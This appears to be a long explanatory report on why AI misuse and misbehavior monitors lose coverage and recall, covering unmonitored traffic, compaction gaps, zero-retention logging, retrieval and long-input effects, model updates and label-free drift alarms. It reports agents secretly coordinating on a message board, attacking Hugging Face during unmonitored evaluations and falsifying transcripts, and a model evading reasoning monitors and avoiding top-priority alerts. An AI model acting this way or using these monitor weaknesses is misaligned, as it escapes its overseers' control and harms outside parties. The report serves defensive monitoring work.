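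The rules can also become narrower. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules. The company retrained the classifier on new data and checked that it would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests. In the company's tests, the system diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a less capable model.

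Most of that reduction came from requests that were very likely harmless, such as questions about lab results. The first version had blocked them as a safety margin. Someone who scored the new classifier against labels based on the launch rules would count these requests as misses and conclude that recall had fallen sharply.

A company may also use several definitions of misuse at once. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planning experiments on avian influenza did all the work on older, weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked it. Anthropic judges that this limited the help the researcher got. A single recall figure for all models can therefore hide low recall on one of them, just as an average over languages can hide low recall in one language.

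Even when the policy stays the same, the choice of labels can affect a classifier's measured performance more than months of drift. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a multilingual safety classifier and reviews disputed labels in seven public benchmarks according to its developers' own written rules. One example was a bare insult aimed at the chatbot, which those rules don't treat as a harmful request. After the corrections, the classifier's average miss rate fell from 9.5 to 3.1 percent, although its verdicts hadn't changed. The developers had an obvious interest in a lower figure, but the 6.4-point difference is larger than the entire loss that Piet and colleagues measured over nine months.

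Independent judges disagree about harm too. When Kumar and colleagues had three people label each sampled text, agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The majority labels for the English texts and for their translations agreed much more closely, at 0.94. Translation mostly preserved whatever made a text harmful, and it was harder to decide whether the text was harmful at all. That decision may also depend on the country. Azime and colleagues wrote their own list of harm categories, with help from experts on AI governance in Africa, because the existing lists weren't written with African countries in mind. A company that expands into a new region may therefore need to change its labels even if its monitor already covers the languages spoken there.

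Relabeling saved test cases is enough only if they include the material that the new rules cover. Anthropic recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development after finding that people had used Claude to write software for rockets and attack drones. A test set made for biology contains no such cases, so relabeling it can't show whether the new classifiers work.

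## How do new products and integrations put activity out of a monitor's reach?

Better labels and retraining only help with activity that reaches the monitor. When a company launches a product, gives its agents a new tool or starts running a model on another internal system, someone has to connect each of these to the monitor. Until they do, the monitor receives none of that activity, so its recall there doesn't matter. This lowers the first factor of coverage, the share of harmful activity that reaches the monitor.

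An operator can't measure that share directly, because it would have to count harmful cases in places it doesn't monitor. It can count traffic, and two traffic figures for OpenAI's internal agents are public, one from the company and one from outsiders.

### Two figures for OpenAI's internal agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local setups.

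The outside estimate came in October from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise in which each nonprofit sent one employee to OpenAI for three weeks, with access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts. A main aim was to estimate what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports the results in detail.

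| Figure | Whose | Traffic it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% monitored | OpenAI, March 2026 | Internal coding agents |
| 75% to 94% eligible for monitoring | METR and Redwood, for the system as of July 2026 | Internal agents that use OpenAI's Responses API, on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 |
| 99.2% eligible for monitoring | METR and Redwood, for the system as of July 2026 | The part of that traffic that comes from internal Codex agents |

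The figures in the first two rows have different denominators. OpenAI's covers coding agents, while the 75 to 94 percent range also covers agents that do other work. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that OpenAI stopped being able to monitor up to a quarter of its agents' activity within months.

An invented example shows how both figures could be right. Suppose a company monitors 99 percent of its coding agents' traffic and 55 percent of its other agents' traffic. If the other agents produce 10 percent of the total, the company monitors 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.55, or about 95 percent of all agent traffic. If their share grows to 40 percent, overall coverage drops to about 81 percent, even though the company hasn't disconnected any monitors and can still truthfully report 99 percent for coding.

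The 99.2 percent estimate is the closest match to OpenAI's March figure. At face value, the unmonitored share of coding traffic grew from under 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent, but the two figures count different things. "Eligible" traffic is traffic that OpenAI meant to send to a monitor, and errors, bugs or overload could still keep some of it from getting there. Errors were probably a small problem, since information the researchers saw suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2 percent of requests.

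The 75 to 94 percent range also leaves out some activity. The researchers excluded agents on OpenAI's internal research inference service, a separate system for running models, because they couldn't tell how many there were. The monitor also didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, although METR heard that OpenAI had monitored some of them between March and June. OpenAI may therefore have monitored a smaller share of all agent activity than the range indicates.

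Published figures would be easier to compare if companies agreed on what to count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes giving the public regular measurements of how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions.

### What went missing in long sessions

OpenAI's monitor used to skip compaction, the step in which an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space in its context window. METR estimated that this left about 10 percent of eligible internal Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July 2026.

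If 99.2 percent of Codex traffic was eligible and the monitor missed a tenth of that, it reviewed 0.992 × 0.90, or about 89 percent of the traffic. A company that looked only at eligibility would have put the figure at 99 percent. The 89 percent figure is rough because nobody had logged the data needed to measure the gap, and METR considered its 10 percent estimate very uncertain.

A gap like this can grow even if the monitor stays the same. Short sessions never need compaction, so a test on short tasks would not reveal the gap. As models improve and people give them longer tasks, more sessions fill the context window and more activity goes unreviewed. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the outside researchers arrived, and they fixed it during the exercise.

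The researchers also found several other weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. CNA and other outlets first reported that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. METR amended its statement on October 29, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one. METR has not checked the fixes.

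*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports two of METR's recommendations for tracking a monitor's coverage. The company should require explicit approval for any request that skips the monitor, and it should compare a record of everything its models process with the monitor's logs. If, for example, the servers handled a million requests and the monitor logged 890,000 reviews, 11 percent went unreviewed, and the company can look up which products those requests came from. This comparison is far easier than measuring recall because it needs no labels. It also catches systems that people forgot to connect, which a list of connected systems would miss.

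### The evaluations where the monitors were off

A monitor that covers a given share of traffic covers the same share of harmful activity only if harm is equally common in the rest of the traffic. The July attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that it is, because the attack began in cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI's misbehavior monitors didn't cover. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" at the time.

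The agents left plenty of evidence for a monitor to find. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 of their transcripts and a large collection of their messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of July 8, some of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began on July 11, so a working monitor would have had more than two days to notice that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. Instead, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible on July 21.

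In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, so a monitor that read only the transcripts would have had a slightly unreliable record. This is a reason to compare transcripts with network logs and other outside evidence, as OpenAI now does for sensitive workloads.

When harm is concentrated in unmonitored traffic, a high traffic figure can be misleading. Suppose a company monitors 94 percent of its traffic, and harmful activity is five times as common in the other 6 percent. The share of harmful activity that the monitor sees is then

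0.94 / (0.94 + 5 × 0.06) = 0.76

If the company monitors 75 percent of its traffic, the same calculation gives 0.375. The factor of five is invented, but misbehavior is probably somewhat concentrated in unmonitored traffic, because the reasons for leaving a monitor off can also make misbehavior more likely. For example, a cybersecurity evaluation gives a model hacking tasks and relaxes its safeguards to find out what it can do. New internal tools may have weaker access controls as well as no connection to the monitor.

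OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Diario TI reports that for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time of the announcement, the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A rule that covers everything a model does is safer than a list of products, because it covers any new product built on the model from the first day. These are OpenAI's own statements, and the estimates by METR and Redwood apply only to the earlier system.

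### Interfaces that the monitor leaves out

Some gaps are known and deliberate. OpenAI has adapted its misbehavior monitor for outside customers but applies it only to models that have crossed the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. Business customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. According to Diario TI, the monitor covers requests with tools sent through the Responses API but not requests sent through Chat Completions, an older API.

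The excluded requests may still face other checks, since OpenAI has separate safeguards against misuse. For misbehavior, however, the share of activity the monitor covers now depends partly on how customers wrote their software. If a fifth of the harmful agent activity runs through an excluded interface, the monitor can detect at most 80 percent of it, however good its recall is. The covered share may change when one large customer moves its agents to a different interface.

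This kind of gap is easier to manage than the one in the July evaluations because the company knows which interface it left out and can count the requests that pass through it. If those requests increase, the company can extend the monitor or stop offering its riskiest models there. But it has to keep counting, because an exclusion that was negligible at launch may become significant later.

### Customers whose data nobody keeps

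Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, want zero data retention. Under this arrangement, the AI company analyzes prompts and responses and then discards them (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

A monitor can still screen each request as it arrives, so the company can accurately report that it monitors all of these customers' requests. But once the company has discarded Monday's requests, the monitor can't compare them with Tuesday's. Its coverage of an operation that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps over several days may be close to zero. OpenAI's external monitor has a similar limitation, because the company's zero-retention commitments can reduce the context available for review.

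Anthropic first tried to end the exception. From June 9, 2026, it required data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, to be stored for 30 days. According to an Anthropic support page, the rule applied to organizations that had zero retention and changed nothing for consumer accounts, whose data the company already kept. Anthropic predicted in a report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention." Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes the complaints that followed and notes that OpenAI still offered zero retention to eligible customers.

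Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, announced a compromise that the company had worked out with more than 100 customers. Until the compromise was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic presumably had no stored history to search for patterns across their requests. A company can therefore reopen a monitoring gap for commercial reasons after deciding that the gap is dangerous.

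### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic released the system as a public beta on November 23. It stores the data that a monitor needs but leaves the customer in control of it. Metz and Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) describe the steps:

1. The customer provides storage in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys.
2. The system writes encrypted records to that storage, which can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. The records stay there for 30 days, in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly.
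3. Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs, carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the records. It looks for patterns across requests that suggest either deliberate misuse or an agent doing more than its user intended.
4. If the software finds something, the customer receives an alert and decides how to respond. The alert describes the case without reproducing the original prompts and responses. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the data behind it.

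This should raise the share of harmful activity that the monitor sees, because the monitor can again look at many requests together. It also makes the customer responsible for much of the last factor of coverage, the share of flags acted on in time. Help Net Security points out that a firm using the system has to staff its own alert queue.

Suppose the system raises the share of activity seen from 0.5 to 0.9 while recall stays at 0.95. If Anthropic's staff acted in time on 90 percent of correct flags and the customer does so on only 50 percent, coverage is about 0.43 both before and after. A bank with a round-the-clock security team could do much better than 50 percent, and a small company might do worse.

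The arrangement suits cases in which the customer is a victim, for instance because someone stole its access key or its own agent went too far. The customer then has strong reason to respond, and it knows better than Anthropic what its staff are supposed to be doing. The arrangement works less well if the people who receive the alert are the ones misusing the model. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organizations, which should make that rarer, and it at least learns from its own alert that something is wrong.

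Periodic scans also take time to find a problem. If they ran once a day, an attacker who finished in an hour would be gone before the alert. Checks on each request still run in real time, but an operation split across several requests gets past them.

The new system also has limits. On Anthropic's platform, its zero-retention arrangement covers requests through the Messages API, but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. Exame's account shows that each added feature needs its own arrangement for storing data, and a monitor that relies on stored data depends on those arrangements too. The account is about where the data is stored, so it doesn't show that Anthropic fails to monitor these features.

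OpenAI has been testing a comparable system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that it looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys the customer controls. Metz adds that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. Any monitor that reads text would then have to run inside the same protected environment, and OpenAI's staff couldn't check the unflagged traffic for what the monitor had missed.

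### Retrieved documents and tool output

A new integration can also change the monitor's input. Many business products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's prompt before the model answers. A monitor trained on short chat messages then receives a question surrounded by pages of company policy or search results. This is a case of covariate shift, because the input looks very different even though the user's intention may be the same.

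In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five language models as safety classifiers, with and without retrieved documents in the input. Three were versions of Llama Guard and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The documents were harmless, so a reliable classifier should have reached the same verdict both times. Adding them changed about 11 percent of the verdicts on users' requests and about 8 percent of those on models' answers. The two remedies they tried helped only slightly.

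A changed verdict isn't necessarily a miss. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and the documents change 11 of its verdicts. If ten correct flags disappear and one earlier miss becomes a flag, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.81. If six flags disappear and five appear, recall only falls to 0.89, even though the monitor now misses six requests it used to catch. The experiment is still worth repeating on a company's own products, because nobody has to label a request to compare two verdicts on it.

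Removing the documents before the monitor reads the request would restore the familiar format, but it would also hide any harm the documents contain or cause. The same is true of removing tool output, the text an agent gets back when it opens a file or runs a command. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a monitor that receives only the user's request and the agent's reply won't have the text that changed the agent's behavior. METR found that OpenAI's internal monitor received everything the agent saw, with a few minor exceptions. This gives the monitor more evidence but makes its inputs much longer.

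### Very long inputs

Long inputs are a particular problem for activation probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 Google DeepMind paper about the company's probes for cyberattack requests, found that existing probe designs had trouble moving from short inputs to long ones.

A probe can miss an attack in a long prompt because of how it combines many values into one score. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a probe can compute a value for each one. Suppose a probe averages these values and flags any input with an average of at least 1. If 200 tokens about an attack each get a value of 10 and all other tokens get 0, the average in a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same passage produces an average of 0.02, so the probe doesn't flag it.

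Many probes give more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each of the 200 tokens counts 50 times as much as an ordinary one, together they carry 93 percent of the total weight in the short prompt but only 9 percent in the long one, where 99,800 ordinary tokens outweigh them. The score falls from 9.3 to 0.9, just under the threshold.

One of Google DeepMind's new designs uses the highest values in an input instead of averaging over all of it, so harmless text around a harmful passage can't dilute it. But a longer input has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each stretch of 1,000 harmless tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a high value by accident, a harmless input of 100,000 tokens has a chance of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. An operator who set the threshold on short prompts would get far more false alarms on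 long ones and might raise the threshold, which would lower recall on short prompts too.

The new design handled changes in length, but Google DeepMind concluded that a probe also needs varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations.

Long transcripts also cause problems for the language models that review a probe's flags, partly because reviewing them is expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation of the July incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 for each of 1,300 transcripts, although some of the money went on other experiments. A company can't spend that much on every session, so its routine reviewer has to work faster and with less context than the investigators had. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

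## What happens to a monitor when the model it watches, or the model it runs on, is replaced?

A monitor can lose recall because the company has replaced a model, even if users and products stay the same. The replaced model may be the one being monitored or the monitor's own, which operators replace to save money or get better judgments.

### Probes and the model they read

Activation probes depend most directly on the model they watch. Training shapes a model's answers, but it doesn't fix which of the model's activations, or internal numbers, carries which information. In a toy model with two activations, suppose a request for help with a weapon produces (3, 0) and a harmless request produces (0, 3). A probe that flags any text whose first activation is above 2 would flag only the weapon request. The next version might swap the roles of the two activations and answer every question just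 as well. The probe would then flag the harmless request and pass the harmful one.

If the next version has a different number of activations, the old probe can't run on it, and engineers notice immediately. The probe can fail silently only if the new version has the same number, as it does when a company trains an existing model a little further. Because that training starts from the old version, the activations may stay close to what they were, and whether the old probe still works depends on how close they stay.

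Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. They used 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and computed the embeddings with two models in the open Qwen family. They then froze the classifier and altered the embeddings of 2,000 test comments by increasing amounts to imitate model updates.

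The classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 85 to 50 percent. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier reaches 100 percent and random guessing gives 50 percent, so changing the threshold can't make this classifier useful again.

The classifier's average confidence also stayed high, falling only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72 percent of the errors came with a confidence above 0.8. Their other figures imply about 80 percent, because the classifier got 48.3 percent of the comments wrong, and confident errors made up 38.4 percent of all comments. With either figure, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A classifier of this type assigns high confidence to any point far from its boundary between toxic and harmless, and a random disturbance can move a point far onto the wrong side.

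### How large was the simulated update?

The damaging disturbance in the paper's main formula rotates an embedding by roughly 31 degrees, not the 1 degree implied by the abstract. The abstract gives the disturbance's size as 0.02, which is about 1 degree if the vector as a whole moves by that much. The formula instead adds separate random noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. Each embedding has length 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√896, or 0.033, and noise of 0.02 is 60 percent of that. Over the whole vector, the noise adds up to 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which produces the 31-degree rotation. The difference matters because almost any update would be dangerous if a 1-degree rotation could ruin a classifier.

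| Stated size | Rotation if each coordinate gets noise of this size | Rotation if the whole vector moves by this much | Reported ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | Falls by less than 5% |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | Near random |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 49.75% |

If the team ran what the formula describes, the classifier was fairly sturdy, since it lost little at rotations of up to 17 degrees.

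Sahoo and colleagues also shifted every embedding in the same direction, and report that performance fell to about chance with the largest shift. This is surprising because, for a linear classifier like theirs, a shared shift raises or lowers all the scores by nearly the same amount. The order of the scores should hardly change, and ROC-AUC depends only on that order. The published formulas don't seem to explain this result.

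The experiment does not show whether real updates are large enough to matter, and the paper lists their size as an open question. Random noise that varies from one comment to the next destroys information, but a real update changes the model in the same way for every text. Much of the information may therefore survive in a different arrangement, and a retrained classifier could find it.

The paper also claims that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic and harmless text harder to separate. The instruction-tuned model scored 19 to 26 percent worse on two measures of separation, but it was also larger, with 4 billion parameters compared to the other model's 0.6 billion. The comparison therefore can't show whether instruction tuning or size was responsible.

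An operator can measure the change between model versions instead of simulating it, by running the same texts through both and comparing the activations. This requires no labels. A better test is to run labeled test prompts through the new version and score the old probe on the resulting activations. The labels remain valid because a request for a weapon is harmful whichever model processes it. If the probe has got worse, the operator can train a new one on the same prompts, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend doing at every update.

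Probes for misbehavior are harder to update because their labeled examples come from the old model's behavior, and the new model may misbehave in other ways.

### Reasoning that reveals less

A monitor that reads the chain of thought works with ordinary text, so a new model can't scramble its input in the same way. But the new model may write down less of what the monitor needs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behavior from, for example, its reasoning. The text has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to be able to interpret it. A model can still skip a step like 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, because the monitor can fill it in.

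Guan and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the company would publish monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on this safeguard. They also added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5. These results form an unusual public record of how monitorability, one factor in a monitor's recall, changes from version to version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in tests where Astra performed a task and a monitor answered a question about what it had done. In one type of test, the testers put a hint in a problem and the monitor had to say whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. The monitor's score combined recall with the share of negative cases it correctly cleared, so a monitor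 that flagged everything would score zero.

OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions, in which nobody asked it to hide anything, and under adversarial ones, in which testers told it to carry out a forbidden side task without being noticed.

| What the monitor sees | Ordinary conditions | Adversarial conditions (sabotage tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower score than for Sol at most lengths | Astra evades it far more often than Sol does |
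| Actions and final answers only | Higher score than for Sol | Detects much more than the reasoning-only monitor |
| Everything | Lower score than for Sol at most lengths | Astra almost never evades a monitor built for high recall |

Under ordinary conditions, most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, or sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, the gap mostly closed for longer texts, though it remained in a few tests. On one set of health questions, something the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of the addition.

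The higher score for actions is less encouraging than it looks. In two sets of tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged more openly what had influenced them. In the other tests, Astra's score was higher because the monitor made mistakes on Sol's records or because Astra concealed violations more clumsily than Sol did.

The monitor may also account for some of the decline. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workarounds in milder terms than Sol had. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower score on short reasoning in those tasks mostly to the monitor's threshold for flagging. Sol may be better at reading reasoning written in its own style. If so, adjusting the monitor would recover part of the loss.

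Measurement error can also produce this kind of decline. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run because the model had almost stopped doing what the monitor was supposed to detect. The test compared 30 attempts with a prompt designed to cause the behavior and 30 without it, and counted small chance differences between the two sets as real cases. The monitor therefore lost points for missing behavior that had not occurred. The team now uses some of the attempts to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor. OpenAI used this correction for Astra, so the same error is unlikely to explain Astra's result.

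### When the model is told to evade

To learn what a model could conceal, which the ordinary tests don't measure, OpenAI first measured how well it follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats compliance with even these harmless instructions as an early warning because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep evidence out of it.

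Forkast, a trade news outlet, reports that a reasoning-only monitor's recall falls below 11 percent when testers prompt Astra to evade oversight, and contrasts this with a figure of nearly 100 percent. OpenAI found that evasion depended heavily on how much Astra reasoned and how much guidance it received, so no single figure describes the loss well. Forkast also links the decline to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation internally. This fits OpenAI's finding about shorter reasoning, since a model that computes more internally needs to write less.

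OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If a forbidden task required a lot of written reasoning, that reasoning revealed the task. The danger is therefore greatest for tasks the model can do with little or no written reasoning, and there will be more of these as models improve.

The monitor that sees everything and had a near-zero evasion rate was built for that particular test, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system did less well, because Astra had some success at avoiding the top priority level, which pages the security team. A lower-priority alert still counts toward recall, but someone may read it too late, so replacing the model can also reduce the share of flags acted on in time.

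When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor raised about half as many flags for serious misbehavior on Astra as on Sol. Astra could be harder to monitor, but that would explain the whole difference only if the monitor's recall were half as high on Astra as on Sol. Astra also stayed within security boundaries better in separate tests.

Those separate tests can become less reliable when the watched model is replaced. In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. An operator who stages misbehavior to test a monitor faces the same problem, because a new model that recognizes the setup may not act as it would in real work.

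According to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which summarizes the model's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, but monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. There is a strong case for giving a monitor both, because the reasoning was more informative than the actions in OpenAI's ordinary tests and less informative in the sabotage tests.

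### A prompt written for another model

An operator can also replace the monitor's own model. This change is easier to test than a change in the watched model, because saved transcripts and their labels stay valid. The operator can run the old and new monitors on the same transcripts and compare their verdicts.

A comparison between two models running the same monitor is fair only if the monitoring prompt suits both. OpenAI tested its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those running on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, two other models in the same family. But OpenAI acknowledged that part of Sol's lead came from the monitoring prompt, which it had optimized for Sol.

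Engineers usually improve a monitor's prompt by adding instructions to correct the model's mistakes, but those instructions may not suit another model. For example, "When in doubt, flag the case" helps a model that flags too little, but gives reviewers far too many false alarms if the next model already flags too much.

OpenAI published no detection rates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose Sol catches 90 percent of harmful cases and Terra 80 percent, both with Sol's prompt. Engineers then spend a week adapting the prompt to Terra, which raises its rate to 86 percent. Six points of the ten-point gap were due to the prompt and four to the model. A company that compared a new model with the old one without adapting the prompt might reject a better monitor. If it installed the new model but kept the old prompt, it would lose recall that a week's work could restore.

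A score threshold chosen for one monitoring model can also fail for its replacement. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gave many language models the same short instruction to rate a text's safety risk from 0 to 1 and reply with only a number. The texts included 49 harmful prompts that had fooled a different classifier. At the same threshold of 0.5, recall among the 19 models that gave usable scores ranged from 49 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

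In Leong's test, replacing one monitor model with another could change recall by up to 47 percentage points, even with the same prompt, threshold and test cases. Chance can't explain a gap this wide, even with only 49 prompts. Some of the spread reflects real differences in ability, and some may come from how the models use the scale, since average scores on these prompts ranged from 0.44 to 0.91.

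An operator that rents its monitor model from a provider may not choose when the model is replaced. Leong notes that results from such services may not be reproducible after the provider changes the version.

### Empty replies read as scores

Replacing the model a monitor runs on can also stop the monitor from producing a score. A conventional language model needs only a few tokens to reply "0.8", so an operator might limit replies to 16 tokens to control costs. A reasoning model first writes hidden reasoning, which counts toward the same limit. If the operator switches to a reasoning model and keeps the limit, the model can use all 16 tokens before writing the score and return an empty reply.

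Leong, whose paper is mainly about alarms for changes in a classifier's scores, tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score for any prompt. With 500 tokens, each model returned valid scores for at least 99 of the 100 prompts, and all three separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly.

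Leong found the problem by accident, in an early comparison where 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every text as almost certainly unsafe. The software that read the replies had scored each empty one as 1.0, the most dangerous rating, though Leong first suspected a side effect of the models' training. The opposite default would score empty replies as safe and let every case with an empty reply through. Leong gives no evidence that any company uses that default.

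The default completely changes what an ordinary test would report for the same broken monitor:

| How the test treats an empty reply | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As unsafe | 100% | 100% |
| As safe | 0% | 0% |
| As invalid | No result (0 of 50 scored) | No result (0 of 50 scored) |

If the system treats invalid replies as harmful by default, a broken monitor would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts. In use, though, it would block everything, and users would complain within minutes. Treating invalid replies as safe is more dangerous because users would notice nothing. A test that counts invalid replies separately exposes the failure under either default, even before anyone looks at recall. The live system should also handle these replies separately. It can send a case with an empty reply to another model or hold it for review, but it shouldn't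 assign a default score.

The test has to count invalid replies separately for harmful and harmless cases, because a token limit that works for one group can fail for the other. Leong found that o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to produce valid scores for half of a set of simple harmless requests, but about 117 tokens to do so for half of the harmful ones. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve predicts valid scores for more than 99 percent of the harmless requests, while o3 produced valid scores for 13 percent of the harmful ones in the actual measurements. The harmful prompts also contained extra text meant to confuse a classifier, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference.

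On a service with a million cases a day, 100 of them harmful, a limit of 80 tokens would produce roughly 2,800 invalid replies to harmless requests and 87 to harmful ones. The monitor would fail to score 87 percent of the harmful cases, but the overall invalid rate would be about 0.3 percent, which looks like ordinary technical errors.

Raising the limit doesn't always solve this. When Leong gave ten models at least 200 tokens, all ten rated the harmless prompts correctly. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still returned no valid score for any of the ten harmful prompts, and o3-mini returned only one. An operator who checked the new setting only on harmless traffic would have missed these failures.

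## How can an operator tell that a monitor is missing more than before?

An operator can't count misses the way it can count empty replies, because a missed case gets a normal-looking score. Although no single score reveals a miss, a change in the overall pattern of scores may mean that the monitor or its traffic has changed. Watching for such changes takes little extra work, since the monitor already produces the scores and nobody has to label anything.

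### Alarms that need no labels

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is a standard way to compare two sets of scores. Each set is plotted as a curve that shows what share of its cases scored at or below each possible value. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 90 percent of cases scored 0.2 or less at launch, but only 65 percent of the latest 100 cases did, the gap at 0.2 is 25 percentage points. The statistic is 0.25 if no other gap is larger.

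Comparing the distribution curves of a monitor's scores catches changes that don't show up in the average. If half the scores rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the average stays the same but the curves move apart.

Two samples of the same traffic differ a little by chance, so the operator has to decide how large a gap should set off the alarm. Leong ran the alarm on 50 streams of ordinary prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the alarm level at the value that 97 percent of those gaps stayed below.

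In the main experiment, each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a different kind. The alarm compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the stream. Leong tested four classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on five kinds of change: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (Singapore's blend of English and other local languages), long multi-turn texts, known jailbreaks, and prompts that software had altered to confuse a classifier.

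The alarm detected 86.8 percent of the shifts over 800 runs. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm sounded after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. The alarm sounded in every changed stream, but the other 106 runs (13.2 percent) were false alarms because it sounded before the change or on the unchanged stream as well.

With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts, but it varied a lot between classifiers. Averaged over both window sizes, it took about 24 prompts to detect a switch to jailbreaks from a small classifier's scores, and about 94 to detect a switch to Singlish from Llama Guard's.

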